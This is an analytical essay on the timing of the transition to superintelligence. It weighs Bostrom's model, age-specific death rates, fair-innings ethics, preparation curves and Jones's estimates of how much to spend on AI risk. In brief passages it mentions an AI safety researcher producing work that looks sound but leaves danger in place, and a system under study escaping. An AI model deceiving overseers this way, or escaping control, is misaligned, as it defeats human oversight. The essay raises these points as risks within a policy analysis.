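The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should think its future is worth much less. Suppose each century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and each century humanity survives has the same value. The expected value of the future is then only four centuries' worth. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before. Even if the value of a century grows with the square of time, as it might for a civilization spreading outward, the total is 180 times the value of the first century, which is large but far from astronomical.

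For the crossing date, what matters is how the future after success compares with the future without a crossing. If R is the value of the first divided by the value of the second, and nobody discounts, the threshold becomes

p* = (h/(h + r)) (1 − 1/R)

If success makes the expected future ten times as valuable, the best wait in the running example is 39 years, about one year longer than if the gain were unlimited. If success adds only 10 percent to the future's expected value, the best wait is about 60 years. Thorstad's objection therefore changes the best wait substantially only when a successful transition improves the future by a small amount.

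The hazard could be higher after the transition than before it. If it is 0.1 percent a year now and 20 percent a century afterward, a successful crossing would shorten humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to about 450. Crossing would be worthwhile only if each year of life afterward were more than 2.2 times as valuable as it is now. Future generations would also carry less weight in a mixed objective, since in 450 years they could no longer outnumber existing people by a factor of millions.

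The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. An aligned superintelligence might end it, or humanity might settle other planets, so that one pandemic or asteroid could no longer kill everyone. But settlement protects only against disasters confined to one planet, and a hostile AI could follow people to the others.

A better reply is based on uncertainty. If there is a 10 percent chance that success reduces the hazard to one in a million a year, and otherwise it stays at 20 percent a century, humanity's expected future after success is still about 100,000 years. But nearly all the value comes from the unlikely case. Anyone who thinks the religious charity's enormous stakes shouldn't settle the donor's choice should have some reservations here too, although 10 percent is far from negligible.

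*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, questions whether success can have a single value. It argues against making existential risk the sole priority, because people can influence the long-term future in many other ways. Focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either very good or very poor, with little in between.

In the timing model, a change over time in the expected value of a successful future acts like a change in the discount rate. If waiting raises that value by 0.05 percent a year, perhaps because institutions improve, the optimal wait grows from 38 years to 44. If waiting lowers it by 0.1 percent a year, the optimal wait shrinks to 31 years. Nobody has measured either effect, and both rates are tiny compared with the changes a few decades of good or bad government might bring.

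### The dispute over leaving future people out

Häggström finds it especially striking that Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only existing people, because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the impersonal one, which would also count future people, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the second analysis appears. In the preface to the forum version, Bostrom concedes that the impersonal analysis "might never get done".

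Häggström also objects that his own concern for future generations has no place in Bostrom's calculation, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Even then, future people would not have consented, because they can't vote.

In the comments on his post, Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view could be one group in a "moral parliament", where delegates for competing theories negotiate. He argues that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to isolate one element at a time, as his earlier papers did with the impersonal view. The 2026 paper is also less of a reversal than Häggström suggests, because Bostrom had already concluded in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should emphasize speed if people now alive have some chance of living to enjoy the benefits.

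One commenter replied that the view is too implausible to be worth developing, because it implies that earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The life-expectancy model is not quite that extreme, since it doesn't favor any gamble with less than about a 3 percent chance of success. But under the model, a generation offered a 10 percent chance of living 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of extinction, with no way to improve the odds, would gain 100 years on average by accepting. If any earlier generation had taken that bet, probably nobody would be alive today.

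Bostrom and the commenter also disagreed about how societies behave. Bostrom thinks governments act more as if they were serving current citizens than all possible future people, and notes that they spend far more on present needs than on nuclear waste or climate change. The commenter accepted that governments care less about future people but denied that they are indifferent to extinction. Survey evidence partly supports both views. Schubert and colleagues found in 2019 that most people, when asked plainly, did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Far more people judged it uniquely bad when told to imagine that the survivors would have a long and very good future.

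Bostrom's defense justifies working out the interests of existing people separately, but not drawing practical advice from those interests alone, as he tentatively does with "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the running example, giving humanity's survival equal weight would postpone the crossing by five to ten years, depending on the scale.

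## Differences between the old, the young and the worse-off

The best date differs among people now alive, because the old lose much more by waiting. Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40 a year is an average over everyone from newborns to ninety-year-olds. In the running example, the life-expectancy formula gives someone with 9 years left a risk threshold of 51 percent, so they do best to cross at once. Someone with 60 years left has a threshold of 13 percent and does best to wait 12.7 years.

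### What real death rates do to the dates

Both results assume that a person's death rate stays constant, which is badly wrong for the very young and the very old. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on American deaths in 2022, a woman of 81 has about 9 years left on average. A constant death rate would give her an 11 percent chance of dying within the year, but her actual chance is 4.9 percent. A woman of 21 has 60 years left on average and a 0.05 percent chance of dying within the year, which is slightly below the death rate Bostrom assumes after a successful transition.

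When the death rate changes with age, the threshold becomes

p* = (μ − m1)/(μ + r)

where μ is the person's death rate at the age they will have reached by the crossing date. The threshold rises as they get older and the crossing risk falls, so the best date is when the two meet. The table applies this to American women in the running example.

| Age now | Average years left | Chance of dying this year | Best wait, constant death rate | Best wait, actual death rates | Crossing risk at that date |
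|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 60 | 0.05% | 12.7 years | 29 years | 2.4% |
| 42 | 40 | 0.2% | 9.4 years | 19 years | 6.6% |
| 60 | 24 | 0.8% | 5.6 years | 12 years | 14% |
| 70 | 16 | 1.6% | 3 years | 7 years | 23% |
| 81 | 9 | 4.9% | None | 2.7 years | 38% |
| 90 | 5 | 14% | None | None | 50% |

With real death rates, everyone but the very oldest should wait longer, and the difference between the best waits for a 21-year-old woman and an 81-year-old woman doubles from 13 years to 26. Crossing immediately is best only for women over about 88 and men over about 86. A 42-year-old woman has 40 years left, the same as Bostrom assumes for the average person, but her best wait is twice as long as his formula gives.

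For a whole population, μ is the average death rate among those still alive at the crossing date. For American women of all ages, the best joint date would be about 14 years away if their age mix were that of a population that neither grows nor shrinks. The world's population is younger. According to INED's *All countries*, a set of United Nations estimates published by the French demographic institute, 7.7 people in every 1,000 will die in 2026, compared with 12.5 in the American example. The best date for everyone now alive is therefore probably somewhat more than 14 years away.

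A joint date of this kind can suit almost no one. Suppose the population is just two women, one aged 21 and the other 81. The date that maximizes their average life expectancy is about six years away, much closer to the best date for the older woman, who can't wait long, than to the best date for the younger. If the transition happened in year 29, the younger woman's best date, the older woman could expect 9 more years of life instead of the 754 she would get at her own best date. If it happened in year 2.7, the older woman's best date, the younger woman could expect 875 years instead of 1,338.

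### Priority for the worse-off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being, whereas prioritarians first apply a function g, which rises ever more slowly, to each person's well-being and then add up the results. A prioritarian would rather give $100 to a poor person than to a rich one even if both would benefit equally. Bostrom gives the example of a rich person who is out of cash and needs a taxi home. The preference therefore doesn't depend on the poor person getting more out of the money.

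Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier transition. People who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose if the transition fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and those who are old or sick may not live to see a safer attempt. The model supports the point about quality of life, though the effect is large only for people who discount the future. The argument also requires that the worse-off receive the benefits. If the treatments took decades to reach poor countries, people there would run the same risk as everyone else for a smaller gain.

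Bostrom also considers the objection that because populations in poor countries are young, the world's poor might have more years left than the rich, and so more reason to wait. He replies that the age structure narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it. But his own shortcut, subtracting median age from life expectancy at birth, suggests that the poor have more years left. With figures from the *Aging Demographic Data Sheet 2020* by IIASA, a research institute in Austria, it gives people in low-income countries about 44 more years and people in high-income countries about 40. Death rates also support the objection. INED puts them at 7.5 per 1,000 in Africa and 11.4 in Europe for 2026, so a smaller share of Africans would die during a year's delay and lose their chance of benefiting.

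The shortcut is crude. Poor people tend to die sooner than rich people of the same age, so the prioritarian argument is stronger when we compare a poor and a rich 50-year-old than when we compare Niger and Italy.

### Who counts as worse off

A prioritarian also has to decide whether length of life makes someone better or worse off. Bostrom goes through four ways of counting it.

If people are worse off when they have fewer years left to live, the old are worse off than the young. Their interests then get extra weight, which makes the best date earlier. With double weight on the 81-year-old woman, the best date for the pair moves from year 6 to about year 4.5.

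**Years already lived.** One argument for a later date is that the young are worse off because they have lived fewer years. Bostrom rejects this with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let whoever gets it live to 50. It seems wrong that the ten-year-old should have the stronger claim to it just for having lived less.

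A ranking by **total years** depends on how long each life will be from start to finish, so the two patients have equal claims. Bostrom thinks this ranking makes the optimal date earlier in rich countries. If medical progress continues at recent rates, he expects people now around 80 to have the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of further progress.

American death rates make that doubtful. At 2022 rates, a woman of 21 will live to about 81 on average, while a woman who is already 81 will live to about 90, having survived the earlier risks. Progress would have to add nine years to the younger woman's life for her to live as long. IIASA projects in its data sheet that women's life expectancy in high-income countries will rise by 3.3 years over three decades. At that pace, she would gain six or seven years over the rest of her life. She would still be the worse-off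 of the two, so the optimal date would move later. Bostrom's result requires faster progress, or a breakthrough in life extension that arrives without superintelligence but too late for the old.

On the "full cup" view, a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little, which makes the best date for the crossing much later. In a strict version, years after seventy count for nothing and life after the crossing is no better than now. The woman of 81 then has nothing to gain or lose. The woman of 21 can already expect to enjoy 46.6 of her 49 years before seventy, and a successful crossing today would raise that to 48.1. If she had to choose between crossing now and never crossing, she should therefore accept a risk of at most about 3 percent, compared with Bostrom's 97 percent for the average person. If life after the crossing were twice as good, she could accept about 52 percent.

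### The fair-innings argument

The full-cup view resembles an older idea in medical ethics. The philosopher John Harris argued in 1985 that everyone should have an equal chance of a "fair innings", a cricketing term for a decent turn at bat. On his view, anyone who has lived that long has received what they are entitled to, and the rest of their life is a bonus that may be given up when others need help to live as long. *One and done?* quotes the health economist Alan Williams, who popularized the phrase, as saying that the principle "calls for self-restraint by us elderly".

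Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, show that prioritarianism supports this conclusion when applied to whole lifetimes. They discuss a choice between saving a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old who would each live ten more years. The gain is the same, so a utilitarian is indifferent. In one version of their prioritarian model, the social value of reducing a person's risk of death is

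g′(V) × (gain in expected lifetime well-being)

where V is the well-being that the person can expect over their whole life, including the part already lived. The 70-year-old has a higher V, because they have already had fifty more years, and g′ falls as V rises. The younger patient therefore comes first. This holds for people with the same incomes and the same risks at every age, so it leaves out the medical progress that Bostrom relies on.

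Giving priority to the young can change the best date abruptly. Doubling the weight on the 21-year-old woman moves the best date for the pair from year 6 to about year 9. Tripling it moves the date to year 29, when the older woman will almost certainly be dead. Dates in between are too late to help the older woman much, and they are riskier for the younger woman than waiting until year 29.

Fair innings has some public support. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that people's answers to hypothetical questions about healthcare fitted fair innings better than two rival principles. Official bodies are divided. *Systemising triage* reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the intensive care society of Australia and New Zealand recommended favoring younger patients when clinical priority was similar, while Spain's health ministry and a Belgian ethics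 committee rejected that criterion. Neither the survey answers nor the triage recommendations concern lives of a thousand years.

Bostrom replies that people who hold the full-cup view confuse age with the things that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness and bleak prospects. A successful transition would remove many of these, so a healthy 80-year-old with centuries ahead could value those years as much as anyone. He adds that old people value their lives even now. In a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

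That is a good answer to the claim that later years are worth little, but that claim isn't part of the fair innings argument. Williams accepted that dying in old age is a misfortune for anyone who wants to go on living, but he argued that dying young is worse and that the old should sometimes give way to the young. The hospital patients said how much they valued their own time, but they weren't asked whether a grandchild should risk death to extend it.

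Bostrom also notes that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably get longer too. An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old would then both be far short of it, and the difference between them would matter less. But people would normally live that long only if the transition succeeds. If it fails, the older person will have had 80 years of life and the younger only 20.

Fair innings doesn't always favor waiting. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* argues that the relevant age is the one at which someone will die without help, rather than their age today. On that reading, a child with a fatal illness has the strongest claim, and needs an early transition even more than the woman of 81 does. Such children are few compared with the healthy young people who would do better to wait, so fair innings probably still favors a later date overall.

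### Parents, grandchildren and consent

Bostrom claims that concern for older and younger relatives roughly cancels out. This is correct for the joint date if the concern is mutual and equally strong. Suppose the two women are grandmother and granddaughter, and each values a year of the other's life half as much as a year of her own. The joint date, found by adding up their wishes, is still year 6, but their individual preferences change. The grandmother now wants to wait 4.5 years instead of 2.7, and the granddaughter about 9 instead of 29. If the granddaughter gives her grandmother's years less than about two-fifths of the weight of her own, she again prefers year 29.

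Prioritarian weights shift this balance because giving extra weight to what old people want also gives extra weight to the relatives they care about, who are mostly younger. Bostrom says this would make the date slightly later.

Even close families would still disagree about the date, and most of the people affected are strangers. One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected to leaving the decision to a "utilitarian social planner". A planner who picks year 6 exposes the 21-year-old woman to a 27 percent risk of death without her consent. That is more than ten times the risk at the date she would choose, and the older woman's gain does not compensate her for it.

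A vote wouldn't secure everyone's consent either. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, and at American death rates a woman of 31 would maximize her life expectancy by waiting about 24 years. If people of all ages voted only to maximize their own life expectancy, about half would want to wait at least that long. After 24 years, roughly three in a thousand of the women who are now 81 would still be alive. Actual votes would probably differ, since people disagree about how dangerous the technology is and many care about more than their own survival.

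Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to postpone the crossing further. In the running example, a 42-year-old woman who decides today would choose year 19. If a new 42-year-old took over the decision every year, none would go ahead until about year 36, when the crossing risk is just over 1 percent. The delay ends because the risk keeps falling, but it lasts almost twice as long as the first decision-maker wanted.

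## How fast preparation lowers the risk

In the running example, the crossing risk falls by 10 percent a year however long preparation has gone on. Real preparation might start slowly, run out of easy problems or leave some risk that no amount of work removes. For any preparation curve, waiting a little longer raises the life expectancy of people now alive as long as

−p′(t) > m0(1 − p(t)) − m1

The left side is the slope of the curve, or how many percentage points the risk is falling per year. The right side depends on the risk itself. When the risk is 30 percent, the right side is 1.7 points a year, so people should wait if the risk is falling by two points a year and cross if it is falling by one. When the risk is 50 percent, a fall of 1.2 points a year is enough to justify waiting.

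Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also concludes from Bostrom's model that even at a risk of 99 percent, the case for waiting depends roughly on how fast the risk falls. Using yearly hazards of 0.75 percent for individuals and 0.1 percent for other existential catastrophes, he finds that a fall of somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year justifies waiting. He expects preparation to lower the risk that fast for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He also criticizes people who would hold AI back over a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how quickly more time would reduce it.

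The table compares four curves that all start at 50 percent.

| Preparation curve | Best wait | Crossing risk at that date | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% a year | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 910 years |
| Falls 10% a year toward a floor of 10% | 8.3 years | 26.7% | 842 years |
| Falls 1% a year for ten years, then 30% a year | 15.5 years | 6.4% | 903 years |
| Falls 30% a year for three years, then 2% a year | 3 years | 17.2% | 1,079 years |

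### A floor under the risk

Suppose preparation can never bring the crossing risk below a floor f, and only the part above the floor shrinks:

p(t) = f + (p0 − f) e^(−rt)

The slope is now r(p − f) instead of rp. Setting it equal to the right side of the waiting condition gives the threshold

p* = (m0 − m1 + rf)/(m0 + r)

With a 10 percent floor, the threshold in the running example rises from 18.6 to 26.7 percent, and the best wait shortens from 9.4 to 8.3 years. People accept a higher risk because waiting can't remove all of it. With a floor of 20 percent, they should wait 6.7 years and accept a risk of 35 percent. With a floor of 39 percent or more, they should cross today.

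A fixed safety standard can therefore make planners wait far too long. If they overlook a 10 percent floor on the risk and insist that it fall to 18.6 percent before they cross, they will wait about 14.6 years and lose 38 years of life expectancy compared with crossing on the best date. If the floor is 20 percent, they will never cross. The floor is hard to detect early, since after a year of preparation the risk is 46 percent with a 10 percent floor and 45 percent without one.

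The risk that preparation cannot remove has less effect on the best date if the aim is humanity's survival. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it shortens the best wait only from 38 years to 37, although it lowers the chance of success from 95 to 86 percent. Waiting adds so little risk that it is worth continuing until preparation has removed nearly all the risk it can.

### Waiting for a breakthrough

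On the third curve in the table, progress is slow until researchers make a breakthrough in year 10. Today the risk is falling by half a percentage point a year, which is less than the 1.2 points needed to justify waiting slightly longer. Life expectancy is 700 years if people cross today, 606 if they cross in year 10, and 903 if they cross in year 15.5.

Today and year 15.5 are both local optima, but life expectancy is about 200 years higher at year 15.5. A rule based only on the present slope selects today, which is the wrong optimum, as also happens with the stalled preparation in Binder's model.

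If the breakthrough comes more than about 21 years from now, though, too many people will die before it arrives, and crossing today is better. The breakthrough also has to be fairly likely. Waiting until year 10, and crossing then if there has been no breakthrough, is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakthrough by then is above about 32 percent.

### When fast gains run out

On the fourth curve, three years of rapid progress reduce the risk from 50 to 17 percent, after which it falls by only 2 percent a year. The best date is when the rapid progress ends. Until then, the risk stays above the threshold of 6.4 percent, so it is worth continuing to prepare. Once progress slows, the threshold jumps to 54 percent, far above the remaining risk.

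The best date hardly depends on the starting risk in this case, since a three-year wait is best whenever that risk is between 19 and 100 percent. Planners instead need to know when progress will slow down.

### Bostrom's multiphase model

Bostrom expects AI safety work to speed up sharply once the system people are worried about exists, and to slow down later. Before that point, in Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they don't know which algorithms and designs will matter. In Phase 2, they can run the real system in restricted conditions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". It fades as researchers solve the easier problems, so he divides Phase 2 into four parts.

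Bostrom works through eight scenarios. The table shows the one in which the system arrives in five years and ordinary progress is 10 percent a year, with the crossing risk starting at 50 percent.

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before the system exists | 5 years | 10% | 29.5% |
| 2a: first work on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 20.6% |
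| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 15.4% |
| 2c: back to the earlier pace | 5 years | 10% | 9.1% |
| 2d: slow fundamental research | No limit | 2% | – |

Phases 2a and 2b together last 1.3 years but reduce the risk as much as six years of Phase 1. The best policy is to pause for exactly 1.3 years and then undergo the transition. This calculation uses Bostrom's middle settings: a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after success, and moderate risk aversion.

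Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. The next table lists his results for the same scenario, in years from now, and the crossing risks they imply.

| Starting risk | Best pause if the system arrives in year 5 | Crossing date | Risk at crossing | Crossing date if Phase 1 can be shortened | Risk at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 months | Year 5.1 | 2.5% | Year 0.3 | 3.5% |
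| 20% | 3.6 months | Year 5.3 | 8.2% | Year 1.3 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | Year 6.3 | 15.4% | Year 4.1 | 19.5% |
| 80% | 3 years | Year 8 | 21% | Year 8 | 21% |
| 95% | 4.5 years | Year 9.5 | 21% | Year 9.5 | 21% |

At a starting risk of 50 percent, the best plan is to obtain the system immediately, pause for about four years, and make the transition almost a year before the system would otherwise have existed. This is what Bostrom means by "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this case, hurrying raises the risk at the transition from 15.4 to 19.5 percent, but people get the benefits 2.2 years sooner.

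The case for speed is much stronger if the system is far off. If it would arrive in 20 years and ordinary progress is 5 percent a year, being able to shorten Phase 1 moves the best date from about year 21 to year 1.3.

### What the slogan depends on

Bostrom concludes that the best pause often lasts months or a few years. Much of this result comes from the lengths he assigns to the phases. Across his eight scenarios and seven starting risks, pausing is optimal in the model in 44 cases, and in 32 of them the pause ends exactly when a phase ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. If the fast progress lasted three years instead of 1.3, many of the optimal pauses would be correspondingly longer.

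The best pauses depend less on how death rates change when the system arrives. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely raise them, because AI just short of full capability could spread biological weapons or destabilize politics. In the scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, doubling the death rate during Phase 2 leaves the best pause at 1.3 years. If the death rate immediately fell to the level expected after a successful transition, the best pause would grow to 6.1 years.

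The advice to hurry depends more on the windfall. If the risk fell by 10 percent a year throughout, the best date with the same settings would be year 8.4, and there would be no reason to want the system before then. A system due in year 20 would still arrive too late, so some of the case for speed comes from what is lost by waiting.

Bostrom also assumes that hurrying affects the risk only by shortening the work done in Phase 1. If companies hurried by cutting corners, the starting risk could rise too. In the five-year scenario, an increase from 50 to about 52 percent would cancel the benefit of hurrying. In the 20-year scenario, hurrying would be worthwhile even if it raised the starting risk to 95 percent. "Swift to harbor" is therefore weak advice when the technology is already close, though if Bostrom's settings are right, it is strong advice for a distant one.

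When the aim is humanity's survival, "slow to berth" can mean a pause of decades. With the phases of the five-year scenario and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best pause is about 39 years, which gives a 91 percent chance of success, compared with 84 percent for a pause of 1.3 years. A planner with that aim also has no reason to hurry through Phase 1, since work in Phase 1 reduces the risk five times as fast as work in Phase 2d.

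### Is late safety work so productive?

The general idea of a windfall is plausible, because engineers usually learn more from testing a machine than from speculating about an unbuilt one. Carlsmith also expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for research, because researchers solve the easiest remaining problems first. But the 70 and 25 percent rates are Bostrom's assumptions, and how to estimate such rates is a separate problem.

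One reason for doubt is that the windfall in Bostrom's model is the same size whether researchers have had 20 years to prepare or none. If they need good tests and theories to learn much from the real system, skipping Phase 1 would shrink the windfall. But skipping it could also enlarge the windfall, since early work might solve some of the problems that researchers would otherwise solve then.

Using the system to speed up safety work creates another difficulty. Carlsmith wants AI to do much of this research because human specialists are scarce and slow, but he stresses that the AI itself has to be safe. Otherwise it could produce research that looks sound but leaves the danger in place. He proposes concentrating first on making the AI that does this research trustworthy. He considers this plausible enough to be a better bet than alternatives such as enhancing human intelligence.

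The multiphase model also treats the system as harmless until the crossing, but a system under study could escape or fall into the wrong hands. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month that this causes the same catastrophe as a failed crossing. In the five-year scenario, the risk of the crossing falls by more than two percentage points a month during Phase 2a, so pausing is still worthwhile. In Phase 2b it falls by less than half a point a month, so the best pause shrinks from 1.3 years to 3.6 months.

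Developers may not be able to pause for long enough. Bostrom says the leading companies are only a few months ahead of their rivals. A company with a four-month lead could complete Phase 2a before a competitor caught up, but not Phase 2b. In the five-year scenario, it would have to make the transition at a risk of about 20 percent or fall behind.

A reader of Bostrom's paper called a similar plan "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after the car-racing film, because it involves accelerating toward the edge of a cliff, then pulling the handbrake and turning at the last moment. Such a plan makes sense only if development can be stopped in time. Bostrom responds to doubts of this kind by arguing that early pauses can fail too. If a pause comes before there is much to study, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. That supports saving the pause for later, but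 not speeding up in the meantime.

### Buying preparation with money

Spending more on preparation could lower the risk without a longer wait. In the running example, suppose extra money made the crossing risk fall by 20 percent a year instead of 10. The best wait would shorten only from 9.4 to 7.3 years, but the accepted risk would drop from 18.6 to 9.8 percent. Life expectancy would rise from 910 to 1,059 years, mostly because the crossing would be safer.

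Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much such spending would be worth. He assumes that AI development will go ahead and that a single extinction risk comes due at the end of a fixed period, so the only choice is how much to spend before then. A typical person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, choosing x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

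Here u is the utility of consumption during the period, δ(x) is the extinction risk, V is the value of the life that follows and β discounts it for delay. The best amount is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this means that

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times yearly consumption per person. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right side comes to 1.8 percent.

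For a fuller calculation, Jones uses a risk curve with a floor:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 e^(−αx)

In this curve, risk falls with spending rather than with time. Without spending, the risk is δ0, and φ is the share of it that spending could remove. In the baseline, δ0 is 1 percent, φ is one half and the period lasts ten years. Jones sets α so that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP in each year of the period, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

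| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The risk comes due in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
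| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending is highest when money is moderately effective, just as waits in Bostrom's model are longest at intermediate rates of preparation. If money does little, keeping it is better, and if money does a great deal, a smaller amount is enough.

The shares are large because the lives at stake are worth so much. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He acknowledges that the analogy is limited and that nobody has shown the pandemic response was the right size.

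Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also draws them at random 10 million times, with the starting risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and wide ranges for the effectiveness of spending. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1 percent, even with no weight on future generations. It is at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the draws and zero in the other third. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. For example, with a starting risk of 0.1 percent and the other baseline values unchanged, Jones's typical person should spend nothing.

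The case for spending something is stronger than the case for any of these percentages, because Jones has no data on how much risk each dollar removes, and his results depend heavily on that amount. A sudden increase to 8 percent of GDP would also be limited by the shortage of specialists that Carlsmith describes, at least until new people had trained or AI could do the work reliably.

If Bostrom is right about the windfall, money can't fully replace time, because some of the most useful work can't be done until the system exists. Funders could still pay in advance for laboratories, tests and trained researchers, so that more gets done in the few months when progress is fastest. That might be especially valuable to a developer whose lead is too short for a pause of 1.3 years.

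## Learning before an irreversible step

Waiting can make a transition safer, and it can also show how dangerous the transition is. Most of the timing models combine both gains into one preparation rate, as Bostrom says of his own. But preparation lowers the risk, while a test only shows what the risk already was. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 99 percent, it averages 50 percent before a test, and the two possible results still average 50 percent. The test is useful only if people would act differently on different results, as doctors did when they measured liver scarring before deciding which hepatitis C patients could wait.

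### A test that takes a year

Suppose the crossing risk in the running example is either 1 or 99 percent today, instead of a known 50 percent. Life expectancy depends only on the average risk, so without a test nothing changes. Crossing today still gives people now alive 700 years, and crossing at the best fixed date, year 9.4, still gives them 910.

The next case adds a perfect test that takes a year and assumes for now that nobody can make the technology any safer. After a good result, people cross. After a bad one, they give up, which leaves them with a life expectancy of 40 years instead of the 14 they could expect from crossing at a 99 percent risk. If the result came instantly, life expectancy before the test would be 713 years. But about 2.5 percent of people die during the year of testing, which lowers it to 696. Crossing without the test is slightly better, and the test is worth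 having only if it takes less than about nine months.

The result is very different if preparation lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, including during the test. After a bad test result, people can keep preparing until year 15.9, when the risk falls to the usual threshold of 18.6 percent.

| Policy | Life expectancy if the risk is 1% today | If it is 99% today | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross today | 1,386 years | 14 | 700 |
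| Test for a year, then cross or give up (no preparation) | 1,353 | 40 | 696 |
| Cross on the best fixed date, year 9.4 | 1,112 | 707 | 910 |
| Test for a year, then cross or keep preparing | 1,354 | 780 | 1,067 |

About three-quarters of the gain over the best fixed date comes from the case where the technology is safe, because people no longer wait eight extra years unnecessarily. Waiting for the test would still be slightly better than the best fixed date if the test took 12 years.

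If the aim is humanity's survival and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the same test raises the chance of success from 95.4 to 96.9 percent. Without preparation, the test would be useless, because a planner in Binder's model would cross whatever the result. The planner prefers even a 99 percent crossing risk to certain extinction in the long run.

### Quasi-option value

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, when the irreversible step was building on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced what they called quasi-option value, and Claude Henry developed a similar idea in the same year. Suppose there are two periods, and that by the second people will have learned θ, which stands for whatever is uncertain now. Let B(1, θ) be the value of the second period if the land has been developed, and B(0, θ)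 its value if the land is still wild. The quasi-option value of leaving the land alone for now is

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning θ, and the second is what they can expect if they choose without learning it. The difference is never negative, since anyone who learns θ can ignore it. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, unlike an older concept called option value, as Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

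A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. In 1984, A. Myrick Freeman disputed that it was always positive, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land. The test without preparation shows the difference. Waiting a year and then crossing blind gives 684 years of life, while waiting a year for the test result gives 696, so the quasi-option value is about 13 years, using unrounded figures. But waiting without the test loses 16 years compared with crossing today, so people should still cross today.

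In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Here the value of information is zero, because the best choice is to cross today whether or not a test is available. The 13 years are the value of the information to someone who had already decided to wait. Hanemann also found that some standard conclusions need changing when people can develop part of the land.

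The analogy with wild land is imperfect because delaying the transition is partly irreversible too. A valley left alone this year can still be developed next year, with the loss of a year's income. But people who die while others prepare can't benefit from a later transition. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that both the costs of a policy and the benefits lost without it may be irreversible. Humanity as a whole loses far less from a year's delay than people now alive do, so the case for keeping the choice open is much stronger on an impersonal view.

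### Waiting to invest

Companies face a similar choice when they can't recover the money they put into a project. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares the opportunity to invest in such a project to a financial call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. A company uses up this option when it invests.

Fisher sets out a two-period version from a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. In an example with made-up numbers, a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $110 this year. From next year the price will be permanently either $160 or $60, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building now brings in $110 this year and an average of $110 in every later year. That income is worth $1,210 today, so the average profit is $210. A firm that waits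 a year builds only if the price rises. Its profit is then $760 in half the cases and zero in the other half, or $345 on average in today's money.

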